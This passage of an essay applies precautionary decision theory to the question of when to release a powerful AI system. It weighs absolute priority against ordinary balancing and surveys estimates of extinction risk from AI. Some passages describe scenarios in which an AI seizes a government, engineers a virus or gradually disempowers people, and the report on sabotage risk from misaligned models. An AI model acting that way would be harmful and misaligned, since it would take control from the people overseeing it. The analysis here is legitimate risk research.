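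The violation would matter little if releases were rare. But a steward who tested each release separately against the limit could make 69 of them, each with a 1% risk, and the combined chance of a catastrophe would be slightly more than half. Criminal courts face a similar problem. As Huemer observes, any standard of proof short of certainty will convict some innocent people over enough trials. A country survives its wrongful convictions and can free and compensate the victims, but humanity cannot recover from extinction.

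The natural repair is to apply the limit to the total. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018), Stefánsson explains what this would cost. A planner could no longer judge policies one at a time or region by region, and would have to evaluate together every policy they will ever consider, which nobody can do. A steward could stay under 1.5% for ever by allowing 0.75% for the first release, half of that for the second, half again for the third and so on. But this leaves later stewards less and less room, and the first steward has to decide how much of the allowance to save for them, much as a trustee decides how much capital to preserve. (Where such a limit should lie in the first place is a separate problem.)

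Huemer also considers narrowing the prohibition to intentional harm. Some moralists hold that intentionally harming the innocent is always wrong, but that causing the same harm as a side effect may be permissible. A bomber pilot can't be sure of avoiding civilian deaths but may be sure of not intending them, so even a prohibition with no tolerance of risk would leave the pilot a permissible option. Jackson and Smith doubted that people can be absolutely certain even of their own intentions. A simpler problem in the case of AI is that hardly any developer intends to kill everyone, so the narrower prohibition would rule out almost no releases.

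### A line with no width

Stefánsson argues that drawing a line always causes one of three problems. If the line is sharp, the smallest possible difference decides everything. If it is vague, the rule either allows the chooser to cycle through the same options or leaves them with no permissible choice.

His example of a sharp line is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the European physics laboratory CERN first ran in 2008. A few critics, including the biochemist Otto Rössler, feared that it would create a black hole and end humanity. Courts dismissed their lawsuits, and CERN's own review found no danger because similar collisions had happened many times in nature. Stefánsson agrees that the experiment was justified, but he doubts that anyone could be 100% certain that Rössler was wrong. If leaving the accelerator off carried no risk of destroying the world, the two-score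 rule would have required CERN to leave it off, however small the risk of running it and however valuable the physics.

CERN could have treated any chance of extinction up to one in a million as too small to count. But a second dissenting professor might then have raised its estimate from just below that threshold to just above it, and no benefit could have justified the experiment.

The two-score rule gives its sharp line unlimited weight, which is much harder to defend than the sharp lines common in law. Most of those are harmless. For example, a driver going 71 miles an hour where the limit is 70 has done something only slightly worse than one going 69, and risks a modest fine at most.

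A vague line between negligible and serious risks avoids this jump. The steward could say that if one in a million is negligible, so is one in a million plus one in a billion. Stefánsson imagines God offering a government a series of deals, each of which raises national income a little more and adds a tiny amount to the chance of extinction. No single step turns a negligible risk into a serious one, so the government prefers each deal to the one before. But twenty million steps of one in a billion add up to 2%, which is not negligible, so the government also prefers the first deal to the last, and its preferences form a cycle. It could avoid the cycle by holding that somewhere in the middle, neither of two neighbouring deals is permissible. But if it had to choose between those two, it would have no permissible option.

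The steward's preferences also form a circle if the steward ignores small differences in risk rather than small risks. Ignoring small differences can seem sensible to someone who doesn't want to wait five years to reduce a risk of one in 52 million. Suppose the steward ignores differences of less than 0.1 percentage points and must choose among three systems with risks of 1%, 1.08% and 1.16%, where each riskier system brings larger benefits. The steward prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, but prefers the first to the third because their risks differ by 0.16 points, so whichever system the steward chooses, they prefer another.

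Some philosophers think a better account of negligible risk would help. In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2017) argues that theories with absolute priorities can give satisfactory guidance under risk. In the proposal of his that Smith and Stefánsson both discuss, a chooser may disregard an outcome whose probability is tiny compared with that of the most likely outcome. Stefánsson replies that a cut-off on this ratio is still a sharp line.

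Smith has a different worry, about how people count outcomes. Suppose one pill in a pile of ten million is poisoned, the rest cure headaches, and anyone may ignore a risk below one in five million. Giving a friend a pill from the pile is then acceptable. If ten pills are poisoned, the risk is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if the chooser lists each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each risk is negligible again. Listing every painkiller separately as well makes every outcome negligible and leaves nothing to base a decision on. Smith thinks that Lee-Stronach's ratio prevents this last result, but that the answer still depends on how finely people divide up the outcomes.

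A steward who ignores any risk below 0.1% could easily miss a 1% chance of catastrophe. That 1% might consist of fifty different scenarios, in which an AI engineers a virus, shuts down power grids, seizes a government and so on, each with a probability of 0.02%. The steward could dismiss all fifty and conclude that the system was safe.

Smith's solution is to judge whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be, rather than how improbable. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car has a fatal crash on a short trip, people will look for a cause, such as failed brakes or a sudden illness. Drawing a poisoned pill from a pile that contains some needs no special explanation, and dividing that outcome into ten less probable ones doesn't change this.

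By this test a black hole at CERN would be negligible, since it would mean that something was badly wrong with accepted physics. Whether an AI catastrophe is negligible depends on the system. If developers cannot reliably control what a powerful system aims at, its acting against them would need no special explanation, and the risk counts however small its probability. But once the risk counts, the steward must compare probabilities again and wait whenever waiting reduces the risk at all. Smith's model therefore handles far-fetched dangers well but doesn't solve the steward's problem. Stefánsson adds that an earlier version of Smith's measure of abnormality is precise enough to create its own sharp line. Smith claims only that decision theory can represent absolute priority, not that anything deserves it.

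### Extinction, and losing control by degrees

The line discussed so far separates probabilities. Stefánsson also discusses a line between outcomes, and he concedes that human extinction may be truly binary, so that almost going extinct differs from extinction in kind rather than degree. If so, nobody has to decide how severe an outcome must be to cross that line.

In a footnote he reports a referee's doubt that extinction and survival differ in more than degree, since the difference may come down to how many people ever live. The usual definition of existential risk supports this doubt. It refers to premature extinction, but humanity may well end some day, and how premature an ending is depends on its date. Still, extinction in the next few decades would come so much earlier than extinction in a billion years that a steward can treat the distinction as either-or without much error.

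Disempowerment is much harder to treat that way. Stefánsson's example of a harm that comes in degrees is a government deciding on a lockdown during an epidemic. If the government counts a certain number of intensive-care patients as a catastrophe, some economic gain would justify risking one patient fewer than that number, but no gain would justify the slightest chance of reaching it. Yet one more patient, sad as that is, can't make so much difference to a whole society.

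Suppose the steward counts a loss of human control as catastrophic if it leaves less than half of the future's value. System A has a 5% chance of leading to a future that keeps 51% of the value, and system B has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to one that keeps 49%. Neither carries any other risk. Under the two-score rule the steward chooses A, because A has no chance of catastrophe. But A's expected loss is 2.45% of the future's value, about 48 million times B's.

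A vague line is just as bad, and it fits how people might actually lose control. A society could let AI run its power grid, then its tax system, then its courts and army. Each step could bring real benefits, and none might seem to be the one that disempowers people. A steward who accepts each step ends up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start.

The steward could avoid drawing this line by giving absolute priority only to preventing extinction. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne have generalised the model to allow either ranking one kind of catastrophe above another or trading the two off. If preventing extinction comes first, the steward would have to accept certain and permanent rule by a cruel dictator if that cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.999999%. If extinction and disempowerment count as equally catastrophic, the steward must prefer a 0.99% chance of everyone dying to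 a 1% chance of people living on comfortably under AI rule. Allowing trade-offs avoids both results, but the steward then has to estimate how bad each kind of disempowerment would be, which absolute priority was supposed to make unnecessary.

### When nobody knows the odds

Defenders of the two-score rule have a practical reply. Bartha and DesRoches argue that people sometimes have to decide even when the probabilities and values are too vague for an ordinary calculation. In a 2023 paper, Daniel Steel and Bartha add that the rule may be a good enough approximation even if it is wrong in theory, and may work better in practice than a model that requires precise probabilities. Stefánsson largely accepts this. He admits that his examples rely on unrealistically exact predictions and thinks people may often be justified in using the rule.

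The reply has some force for AI. A steward may not know whether early release carries a 2% or a 10% risk but still have good reason to think five more years of testing would reduce it, and the rule requires only that comparison. When the extra safety is substantial and the benefits can wait, the rule gives the right answer with very little information. It gives the wrong answer when safety work is nearly complete, because the benefits then matter far more than the remaining risk. A sensible steward might use the rule for the first few years, then stop when safety progress slows.

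Vagueness doesn't make every form of precaution consistent, though. In 2006 Martin Peterson argued that the precautionary principle contradicts other reasonable rules of choice, and critics objected that he had assumed people could always compare likelihoods and values. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, drops that assumption and still finds a contradiction. One version of the principle forbids whichever act is more likely to end in catastrophe and treats equally risky acts as equally acceptable. Suppose two acts carry the same risk of extinction, but the second is more likely to cure a disease. This version allows either act, but by common sense, only the second is acceptable. The two-score rule avoids the contradiction because it uses benefits to break ties.

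The practical defence also assumes that the steward knows which option is safer. If waiting is also dangerous, the disagreement may be about which option is safer.

### The dangers of being careful

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson attacked what he called the catastrophe principle, the view that the mere possibility of a catastrophe is reason enough to prevent it. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite happiness is worth any sacrifice. A well-known objection to the wager is that another god might punish the believer. Similarly, a precaution against one catastrophe might cause another. Cutting greenhouse gases could conceivably lead to economic collapse and then nuclear war. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough, the principle forbids the precaution too.

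The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that strong forms of the principle paralyse anyone who takes them seriously, because regulating, not regulating and everything in between all carry risks. In his view, people think the principle gives clear advice only because they overlook some of those risks.

Comparing probabilities answers both objections up to a point. Bartha and DesRoches maintain that their rule does not lead to the paralysis Sunstein describes, and they are right as long as the least risky option is permissible. The possibility that a climate treaty causes a nuclear war counts only according to its probability, which is presumably far lower than that of the harm the treaty prevents. But the steward now has to add up the risks of catastrophe from every source, including those unrelated to AI.

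*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) applies this to the timing of AI more capable than any human. Delay gives people longer to make such a system safe, but it also leaves them exposed for longer to other dangers the system could protect them from, such as engineered diseases. McAleese argues that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the danger from AI is high relative to all the others combined, and to increase it if that danger is low.

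Suppose the steward whose risk halves every five years also faces other dangers, which add a 0.3% chance of catastrophe in each five-year period until the AI is safely released and ends them. The total risk is then 2% for releasing now, 1.30% after five years, 1.10% after ten and 1.15% after fifteen. The steward now has a reason to stop waiting after ten years, even without considering the benefits. Absolute priority is therefore much less extreme than it first appeared, because minimizing risk can require releasing the AI.

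If the other dangers add more than about 1.01% every five years, the same rule requires the steward to release the system immediately, at a 2% risk. A change from 1.00% to 1.02% would therefore switch the decision from waiting to releasing, yet nobody can estimate the chance of a civilisation-ending pandemic or war to a fiftieth of a percentage point. Someone who weighs everything would let other considerations settle such a close call, perhaps including the patients who would die during a delay, but absolute priority doesn't allow that.

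The example also strongly favours release by assuming that the AI would immediately remove all the other dangers, although the same technology might help someone build the engineered disease. If the AI removed only half of those dangers, the case for hurrying would be correspondingly weaker.

### Paying for protection against everything

Preventing a catastrophe also takes money and effort, and society faces several possible catastrophes. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when applied to one catastrophe at a time. Even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost, society shouldn't necessarily avert them all.

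Suppose a country faces ten deadly threats, and eliminating each would cost 12% of its remaining income. Removing one threat may well be worth that cost. Removing all ten would leave people with 28% of their original income, and long before that, each further sacrifice would hurt far more than the first. Someone who gives absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe would still remove all ten. That is hard to accept, although the country might reasonably pay a great deal if each one threatened extinction.

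A steward with a fixed budget must still divide it among the threats. According to Stefánsson, Steel and Bartha extended the two-score model to cover several catastrophes. If the catastrophes are equally bad and more than one can happen, the chooser minimises the expected number that occur. If any one would make everything after it irrelevant, as extinction would, the chooser minimises the chance that any occurs.

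Giving absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe doesn't require spending everything on the largest threat. Suppose a steward has £6 billion. Each successive billion spent on controlling AI would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01 percentage points, and the first three billions spent on preventing pandemics would cut it by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. Spending all six billion on AI removes 0.31 points. Spending four billion on AI and two on pandemics removes about 0.36, so the steward splits the money even though AI is the greater danger.

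Steel and Bartha also argue that their approach can recommend balancing disaster prevention with other needs. It clearly can when more spending on prevention would achieve nothing, or when schools and hospitals themselves make a society better able to avoid disaster. But if spending another pound on prevention would still improve safety a little, and spending it on a hospital would not, the rule requires spending it on prevention.

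### Could faster growth be safer?

Some economists go further and argue that a society that wants to survive should speed up technology in general. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) accept that faster progress may make each year more dangerous for a while, but argue that it also shortens the time a society spends at each level of technology. Since richer people will give up more of their income for safety, growth could also bring a period of low risk sooner. The risk would then follow what economists call a Kuznets curve, first rising and then falling as the society gets richer.

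Suppose a society must pass through a dangerous stage with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 4.9% if the stage lasts fifty years, but about 2.5% if progress is twice as fast and the stage lasts twenty-five. Pausing midway would be dangerous. In an early version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner concluded that even a short period of stagnation could substantially harm humanity's long-run chances. He also found that an eventual catastrophe is unavoidable if risk grows too quickly with the size of the economy and research has diminishing returns.

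Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that many studies assume stagnation is perfectly safe, which is false if any dangerous technology already exists. They find that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. Below that rate, faster development both increases consumption and reduces total risk. A steward who gave survival absolute priority would then want growth, which would also benefit people waiting for better medicine. Above that rate, safety and benefits conflict again.

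How much of this applies to AI depends on where the danger comes from. According to a summary of *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model ties the risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. People could spend less on consumer goods to be safer, as the model predicts, while their laboratories kept inventing more dangerous technologies.

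Getting richer might also make people less willing to take risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains Aschenbrenner's case for acceleration but draws a more cautious lesson from standard economic models. In these models, societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth as they get richer, so, other things being equal, safety deserves more weight than speed. If transformative AI might arrive soon, a few years in which safety technology advanced faster than dangerous technology could be very valuable. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario in which AI-driven growth raises the risk of extinction as consumption rises. If extra consumption loses value quickly enough as people get richer, a planner in that scenario will accept very little risk however fast the economy would grow.

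In an online discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader of Aschenbrenner's early paper raised two further doubts. The first came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had argued that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, and gains more from extra computing power. If he is right, general growth helps the dangerous projects most. The second used Bostrom's comparison of inventing to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys whoever invents it. Faster growth means drawing the balls faster without changing how many are black.

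In the fifty-year example, if doubling the speed of progress also doubled the annual risk to 0.2%, the total risk over twenty-five years would still be about 4.9%. The steward's 2% is a risk of this second kind, because it comes from the release rather than from each year that passes. Hurrying would not reduce it, and would skip the five years of safety work that would halve it.

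## How small a chance of catastrophe may a steward disregard?

Almost anyone would want a steward to take a 2% chance of catastrophe seriously. Under absolute priority, the steward must also take a chance of one in a trillion trillion seriously. Ordinary balancing seems to avoid this, because any fixed loss counts for little if its probability is low enough. Suppose waiting five years would remove the risk altogether, and V, the value of the future, is 1,000 times G, the value of having the benefits five years early. Then releasing the system now is better whenever the risk is below about one in 1,000.

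But suppose the steward sees a one-in-a-million chance that people will settle other galaxies and that V will be a trillion times G. This possibility adds a million G to the expected value of the future, a thousand times as much as the likely case, and the acceptable risk falls to about one in a million. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a tiny probability of a vast outcome determines the decision.

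### Fifty thousand deals with the devil

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999 × 0.999, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by a tenth of a per cent.

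| Swaps accepted | Years of life on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1 followed by 100 zeros | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 1 followed by 10,000 zeros | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | less than one in 10²¹ |

Each swap looks good, but anyone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of ranking such gambles has one of three faults. A reckless ranking puts the last ticket above the first. A timid ranking puts some ticket no higher than the one before it, however many years the devil adds. An intransitive ranking puts each ticket above the one before but doesn't put the last above the first.

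Timidity seems less like common sense once one looks at the swap it rejects. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A first change raises the number saved by a win to 10,000, except that in one win in a hundred a fault reduces it to 999. A second change raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number in the faulty case to 998. After a thousand such changes, a win usually saves an enormous number of people, but the faulty case saves no one, so the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. A timid person has to say that at least one of those changes was not an improvement.

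A steward who gives safety absolute priority is as timid as anyone can be, and would refuse the devil's first swap if the ticket were humanity's survival. A steward who values the future enormously can also refuse it, but out of recklessness about losses, which means accepting a certain and serious harm now to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. Both might give up a cancer cure to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk, but only the second would change that decision after learning that the future was worth less.

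Recklessness also has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any guaranteed finite one. They also find that even someone who only thinks a reckless theory might be true will act recklessly if they average over theories in the usual way.

### In defence of the long shot

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that avoiding fanatical conclusions is worse than accepting them, though most philosophers treat such conclusions as a sign that something has gone wrong. In his example, a donor can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly save one person from malaria, or to research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. His own intuition favours the malaria charity, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. He cites experiments in which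 jurors were as ready to convict when fingerprint evidence had a one-in-100 chance of a false match as when the chance was one in a million.

Wilkinson's most striking argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley. Suppose a donor thinks that a long shot at saving any number of lives, however large, is no better than saving one life for certain. Suppose the donor also cares about total well-being across all of history, including that of the people of the Indus Valley, about whom archaeologists know little. If the donor's uncertainty about those people is wide enough, the long shot gives at least as good a chance of reaching every possible total, and a better chance of reaching some. By a principle that hardly anyone disputes, the long shot is then better. Yet the donor knows that if years of excavation removed the uncertainty, the long shot would again be no better, whatever the archaeologists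 found. He defends a version of this argument against two critics in a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

This is a serious problem for a firm rule of ignoring small probabilities, at least for those who add up well-being across history as Wilkinson does. It supports absolute priority less, because fanaticism, as he defines it, requires only that for each tiny probability some payoff is large enough to be worth the gamble. A steward can accept that and still hold that, for a future of any given finite value, some risks are too small to matter.

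Fanaticism does not always favour caution either. If early release had a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing an unimaginably good future that delay would lose, a fanatical steward might have to release at once. The decision would then depend on comparing tiny chances like this one, and nobody has good evidence about any of them.

### When the tail decides the sum

The economist Martin Weitzman found a similar difficulty in climate change. Studies gave a most likely range for global warming and a small chance of something far worse. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he estimated that if governments tightened their policies only gradually, the chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries was roughly 5%, and the chance of more than 20°C was roughly 1%. He called these figures extremely crude. His main point was that the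 unlikely extreme of such a distribution, its tail, can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis.

Suppose a collapse that leaves people with a tenth of their present consumption does 10 units of harm, a collapse to a hundredth does 100 units, and so on. If the probabilities are 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, each step adds 0.1 units to the expected harm, and the total grows without limit. If each step is instead a hundred times less likely than the one before, the steps add 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and the total never exceeds 0.112. So the answer depends on how fast the probabilities fall at levels of disaster that nobody has observed.

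Weitzman argued that the probability of a catastrophe tends to fall slowly as its size grows. People have to estimate from limited data how widely outcomes vary, and their uncertainty about that spread makes extremes more likely than a bell curve would suggest, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. He proved in his "dismal theorem" that if the possible loss has no known limit and people are averse to risk in the usual way, the value of protecting future consumption can grow without bound. He called this a very strong form of a "generalized precautionary principle". An economist can keep that value finite by setting a floor below which consumption cannot fall, but it then depends on where the floor is and on how much money people would give up to protect civilisation.

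William Nordhaus, whose models Weitzman was criticising, granted in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the choice of distribution matters, but argued that the theorem applies only in special circumstances. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) gives the example of an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. On Weitzman's assumptions about how people value consumption near zero, they should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million. Nordhaus thought it more realistic to treat ruin as extremely but not infinitely bad.

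He also looked for fat tails in economic history. In records from 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, output fell by more than half over a decade in about 1.1% of cases. But the frequency of larger falls dropped quickly enough for the sum to stay finite, unless people are far more averse to risk than they normally seem to be. He used Antarctic ice cores to argue that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by at most about 12°C.

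We can learn little about AI from either set of records, because no country's output has ever fallen because people lost control of a machine. Nordhaus himself listed "robotic enslavement" beside asteroids among the exotic possibilities that call for attention to the tails. His asteroid example still applies to AI, and it is as much an objection to absolute priority as to Weitzman's argument, since a steward who followed that rule would also pay the $10 trillion. Weitzman's argument survives only as a warning that a cost-benefit calculation may depend almost entirely on two numbers that nobody knows well, the chance of the worst outcome and the value of avoiding it.

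### A cut-off or a mechanism

One way to keep remote possibilities from dominating a decision is to ignore any probability below a fixed threshold. The idea goes back to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Later in the century, the naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of one in 10,000, roughly the chance in his mortality tables that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. Healthy men of that age don't worry about dying before tomorrow, so Buffon thought people could treat any smaller chance as zero.

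He was thinking of one man's death. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. A cut-off of one in a million still allows 8,000, and the risks from many separate releases can add up however low the cut-off is. A steward who ignored chances below one in a million would also have no reason to take even cheap precautions against them, such as buying a £10 part that would eliminate a one-in-two-million chance of human extinction.

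Defenders of cut-offs sometimes argue that nobody can estimate probabilities with perfect precision, so people must be free to treat very small ones as zero. Wilkinson replies that the cut-off would then need the same allowance for imprecision, so anyone who may ignore a chance of one in a million may also ignore two in a million, then three in a million, and so on up to certainty.

Beckstead and Thomas revise the cut-off so that a large risk can't be ignored by splitting it into small scenarios. The chooser groups the very worst outcomes together, and likewise the very best. If each group's combined probability is below the cut-off, the chooser uses these outcomes only to break ties. But with the cut-off at 1%, the steward would still ignore a 0.99% chance of extinction whenever release brought the slightest ordinary benefit. They reject this version too, as an extreme kind of timidity.

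The alternative is to ask whether anyone can explain how the catastrophe would happen. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, finds that writers on precaution agree on very little except that a threat must be realistic before it justifies protective measures. Henry Shue calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". In Hopster's own version, the size of a threat may lower the amount of evidence needed for action only once there are good grounds for taking the threat seriously. The fear that 5G phone masts will ruin people's health lacks such grounds, so the number of phone users makes no difference.

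Martin Smith's test of abnormality works similarly, excluding outcomes that would need a special explanation. *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* describes a shopper choosing between supermarkets, where the route to one passes some diplomatic buildings. The shopper might crash into an envoy who is on the way to urgent peace talks and so cause a nuclear war. Smith thinks the shopper may ignore such possibilities, even though they could outweigh distance and prices if they counted.

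Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson object that this allows people to ignore severe dangers, such as building materials that give off unusually large amounts of radon, a radioactive gas. Smith answers that whether people may ignore such a danger depends on their evidence. If a builder knows only that radon levels are low on average, a high level in one batch needs no special explanation, so the builder has to consider it. If the batch has passed thorough tests, a high level would need explaining, so the builder may ignore the possibility. Likewise, a good record with earlier AI systems doesn't entitle a steward to ignore the danger from a new one, although thorough tests of the new system might.

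Tests of realism don't do away with probabilities. Hopster concedes that anyone with grounds for calling an outcome realistic has some evidence for it and could express that evidence as a rough probability. Someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough. Smith's theory permits people to ignore abnormal outcomes but doesn't require them to, so it is less helpful to a steward deciding how much danger other people should face.

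A steward may also fail to think of how a catastrophe could happen. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing, and the bomb yielded 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Before the test, nobody could have described how that accident would happen, so a steward who considered only risks with a known mechanism would have disregarded it.

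### Burning the atmosphere

Scientists had already faced a larger question of this kind in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse and set fire to the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, soon concluded that it could not. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the case in a 1946 Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, after three atomic bombs had exploded in 1945. Such a fire can spread only if the burning air gains energy faster than it loses it. They calculated that, at any temperature, the air would lose more energy as radiation than it gained from fusion. They still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and rested on few experiments.

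Arthur Compton, who had supervised the early bomb research, wrote in a 1956 memoir that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind, which seems to give preventing extinction absolute priority. But the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him, reported in 1959 that he had been prepared to continue if the chance of destroying the Earth was no more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe later dismissed the story and insisted that there had never been any such chance. The 1946 report partly supports Bethe, since its method compares energy gains and losses and doesn't produce a probability. If Compton did use the figure, he was accepting about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people.

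Particle physicists produced a more careful number in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to open a collider for heavy nuclei. Some people feared it would create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that might convert all the matter it touched. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz used the harmless collisions that cosmic rays cause in space to calculate that the chance of catastrophe was below one in 50 million. CERN later used the same kind of argument for its own collider.

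The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) that this was much less reassuring than it sounded. With six billion people alive, a risk of one in 50 million meant up to 120 expected deaths, and no authority would approve an experiment in pure physics that it expected to kill 120 bystanders. Kent calculated that consistency with the usual rules on radiation hazards required a risk below about one in a million billion a year, even if future generations were given no weight. One in 50 million was an upper limit, not a best guess, and physicists had separate theoretical reasons to think the real chance was far smaller. But Kent was right that nobody had justified the standard of safety before declaring that the collider met it.

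Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that a calculated risk of one in a billion is the real risk only if the calculation is sound, and scientists make mistakes in theories, models and arithmetic far more often than one time in a billion. Suppose an argument for safety has a one-in-1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is, the chance of disaster is also one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

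A flawed proof of safety is not evidence that colliders are dangerous, and the true risk may still be negligible. But a steward can rarely use a single argument to justify confidence that a risk is below one in a billion, so a very low cut-off is hard to apply even when everyone agrees on it. Several independent arguments, such as the theoretical and cosmic-ray arguments for collider safety, justify more confidence than one.

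### Is AI a remote risk?

For AI, most published estimates are far above these levels. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and published the results in a journal in 2025. The median answer for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with good records of forecasting ordinary events gave a median estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, while specialists in AI risk gave 3%.

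Even 0.38% is more than a thousand times Compton's supposed limit. It is about 190,000 times the collider bound that Kent thought too weak.

Companies usually describe the risk from particular models in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of harmful independent action by the models Anthropic was running in summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026 the company also described the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research as very low. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

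METR reviewed the new rating in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is much weaker evidence of safety than a builder has when the materials have passed a thorough test. A steward could rely on limited capabilities for the models METR considered, but not for a more capable successor.

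Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think nobody should base policy on the percentages. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they point out that insurers estimate risks from records of similar events, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested theory. People forecasting extinction by AI have neither such records nor such a theory, so they rely on personal judgment. A good track record on elections and wars doesn't help much, because it can't show whether a forecaster can tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance of an event that has never happened. Specialists and forecasters in the 2022 tournament exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly moved closer together.

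Further evidence suggests that the numbers reflect people's general outlook. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper and found that they fell into two camps, one regarding AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried tended to be the least familiar with the main arguments about safety. This makes low estimates less reassuring, but it doesn't make the high ones accurate, since people may study a danger because it already frightened them.

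In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor again reject using such probabilities in cost-benefit calculations. They recommend measures that would help under many assumptions, such as stronger defences against cyberattacks, and warn that confining powerful AI to a few organisations could itself make society more fragile.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case against treating 5% as a measurement, but unreliable estimates are no reason to treat the risk as zero. To disregard AI as Buffon disregarded sudden death, a steward would need to be confident that the chance was tiny, and they think nobody can have that confidence. Suppose a steward is 90% sure that the risk is one in a million and gives the other 10% to its being 5%. The overall risk is then about 0.5%, almost all of it from the 5% estimate, which the steward thinks is probably wrong. The 90% and 10% are personal judgments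 too, but the steward would have to give the 5% estimate an extremely small weight to make the overall risk negligible.

Unreliable risk estimates don't justify absolute priority either. A steward who can't tell whether the risk is 0.4% or 25% still knows that patients will die during a delay. The dangers of waiting, including the concentration of power that worries Narayanan and Kapoor, are just as hard to measure.

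Often the steward only needs to know whether the risk is above or below a threshold. Suppose again that five years of safety work would halve the risk, whatever it is. If V is 1,000 times G, waiting has the higher expected value whenever the risk of releasing now is above about 0.2%, so the decision is the same whether the risk is 2% or 20%. Economists derive such thresholds from much fuller models than this one. The published estimates are all higher than 0.2%, but they cover every AI system over decades, and a steward would have to judge how much of that risk comes from the release in question.

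If V is only 50 times G, the threshold moves to about 3.8%. The forecasters' 0.38% and the specialists' 3% are below it, while the surveyed researchers' 5% and Amodei's 25% are above it. The decision then depends on numbers that nobody can defend, so the steward has a strong reason to gather better evidence about the system before releasing it.

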